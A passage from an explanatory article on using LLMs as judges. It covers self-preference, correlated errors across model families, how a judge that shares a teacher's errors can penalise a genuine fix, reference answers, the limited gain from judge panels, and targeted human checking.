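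A judge that can't answer a question may also struggle to grade answers to it, whoever wrote them, and this can look like favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, this general difficulty with grading explained about 90% of the measured self-preference.

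Judges still showed some favoritism toward their own wrong answers. In the MMLU test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, compared with roughly 43% for other models' wrong answers. On questions about truthfulness, three judges favored their own wrong answers by 9 to 12 points.

The 90% figure is bad news for anyone measuring inherited errors. A judge that would have made the same mistake can accept it from any student, so choosing a judge from another company may not avoid the problem, as it could if most of the problem were favoritism.

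### How often do models share an error?

Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that having the same developer raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong option by only about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on the other. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Someone choosing a judge therefore can't always tell from the names whether two models are related.

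Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across six leading judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs from the same company.

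In *HalluScore* (2026), models from the same family seemed more likely to hallucinate on the same questions. The overlap was 61.6% for two Claude models and 65.8% for two DeepSeek models, while it was often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. But GPT-5 also hallucinated less, which would lower its overlap with any model. Two models that hallucinate on the same question may also give different false answers.

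Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models agree on a false answer in free text, where a wrong birth year could be any of dozens. Tan and colleagues, for example, found that few of the errors that a Qwen model made consistently were also consistent errors for a Llama model. Agreement also depends on the type of fact. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the Rust programming language, 55% of invented modules appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other invented items.

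The share of the teacher's errors that a judge also makes therefore varies by judge. If the judge is the teacher itself, it should make nearly all of the same systematic errors.

### When a better student gets a lower score

Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions, and 140 of its answers are errors inherited from the teacher. The judge, which has no reference answers, would give the same false answer as the student on 84 of those 140 questions and the correct answer on the other 56.

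The developer then finds a remedy that corrects all 140 errors and changes nothing else. True accuracy rises by 14 points. The judge, however, now sees 1871 where it expects 1874:

| What the judge would answer | Questions | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's false answer | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| The true answer | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Total | 140 | 84 | 56 |

The judge accepts 28 fewer answers, so the student's score falls by 2.8 points. A developer relying on the score would reject a remedy that had worked perfectly.

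More generally, if the judge shares $S$ of the corrected errors and knows the truth about $K$ of them, the score for $N$ answers changes by

$$\frac{K-S}{N}$$

If the judge would give a third answer, it rejects the student both before and after, so that question doesn't change the score. The score falls whenever the judge shares more of the errors than it answers correctly. If the judge were the teacher and shared all 140 errors, the 14-point gain would look like a 14-point loss. If it shared only 14 and answered the other 126 correctly, the score would rise by 11.2 points, close to the true gain of 14.

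Teaching the student to abstain on these questions would look even worse with the original judge. The student would stop making 140 false claims, but its accuracy score would fall by 8.4 points because the judge had been marking 84 of them correct. Correcting the score with error rates measured on the original student wouldn't help in either case, because the remedy changes those rates.

Real judges don't simply compare each answer with their own. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found that eleven judges overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. A lenient judge might accept some of the 84 true answers despite its mistaken belief, and accepting 28 would cancel the fall. But it would probably also have accepted some of the other 56 errors before the remedy, which would hide part of the improvement.

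Kim and colleagues saw the same mechanism in real data when they used one model's answers to grade others on MMLU. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

### Reference answers and unrelated judges

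A reference answer is the most direct remedy. In the 1,000-answer example, a judge that followed its references would report the full 14-point gain.

Judges don't always follow the reference answers they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced true reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

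Wrede's case is the reverse, since the reference is true and the judge is mistaken. Lee and colleagues also tested questions that the judges had answered wrongly, and found that the judges graded about as accurately with the original reference as with one that matched their wrong answer. This suggests that judges override a reference mainly when they know the subject well, and so are less likely to override a correct reference for an obscure birth year.

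References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges using references wrongly accepted only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out valid answers. A developer can therefore trust such a judge more when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. Adding retrieved facts helped the judge recognize true answers that were missing from the references.

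When there are no reference answers, a judge from another model family should at least reduce the preference for the teacher's style. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a check that compares a suspect judge's scores with those of a control judge from neither student's family. If the two judges disagree about which student is better, the developer should suspect bias. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both judges may have learned the same falsehoods.

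Asking the judge to answer the question first is risky for obscure facts. When Lin and colleagues had judges use their own answers as references, grading depended much more on whether the judge knew the answer. On MMLU-Pro, the method helped only judges that could answer more than half of the questions. On the 84 shared errors, it would encourage the judge to reject correct answers.

### Why a panel adds little

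Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake, but only if most of them don't make it too. The usual measure of how much independent information a panel provides is its effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. At a correlation of 1, they count as one.

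In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation among the judges was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The panel matched the majority view of 100 people 72.0% of the time, and its best member matched it 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

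These sentences can be ambiguous in a way that birth years aren't, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Voting was also disappointing on Colombian law, where every question has a definite answer. The majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Adding different kinds of judges helps somewhat, though judges that are more independent can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three-company panel.

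Even independent judges wouldn't fix the problem in the 1,000-answer example. Suppose three judges each have a 60% chance of sharing any given inherited error, independently of one another. At least two of them would share it about 65% of the time, so the panel would share about 91 of the 140 errors instead of 84. The score would fall by 4.2 points after the remedy. If all three judges shared the same 84 errors, the score would still fall by only 2.8 points.

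Disagreement on a panel still helps decide what people should check. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, though voting often failed to select it. Unanimous answers need some checking too, because Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items they all agreed on. Even very different graders can strongly agree on a false answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated a specialized grading model's most confident errors in 96% of verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from their usual grading habits.

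### What should people check?

To test a remedy, people only need to check the 140 of the 1,000 answers that changed, because the rest can't affect the difference between the two versions of the student. A developer could draw 50 of the 140 at random and have someone look up each fact in a reliable source, without telling them the judge's verdict or which version gave which answer.

If the remedy works as in the example, the checker will find 50 false answers before the remedy and 50 true ones after it. The same sample would also show the judge's mistake, because the judge would have accepted about 30 of the false answers and rejected their corrections.
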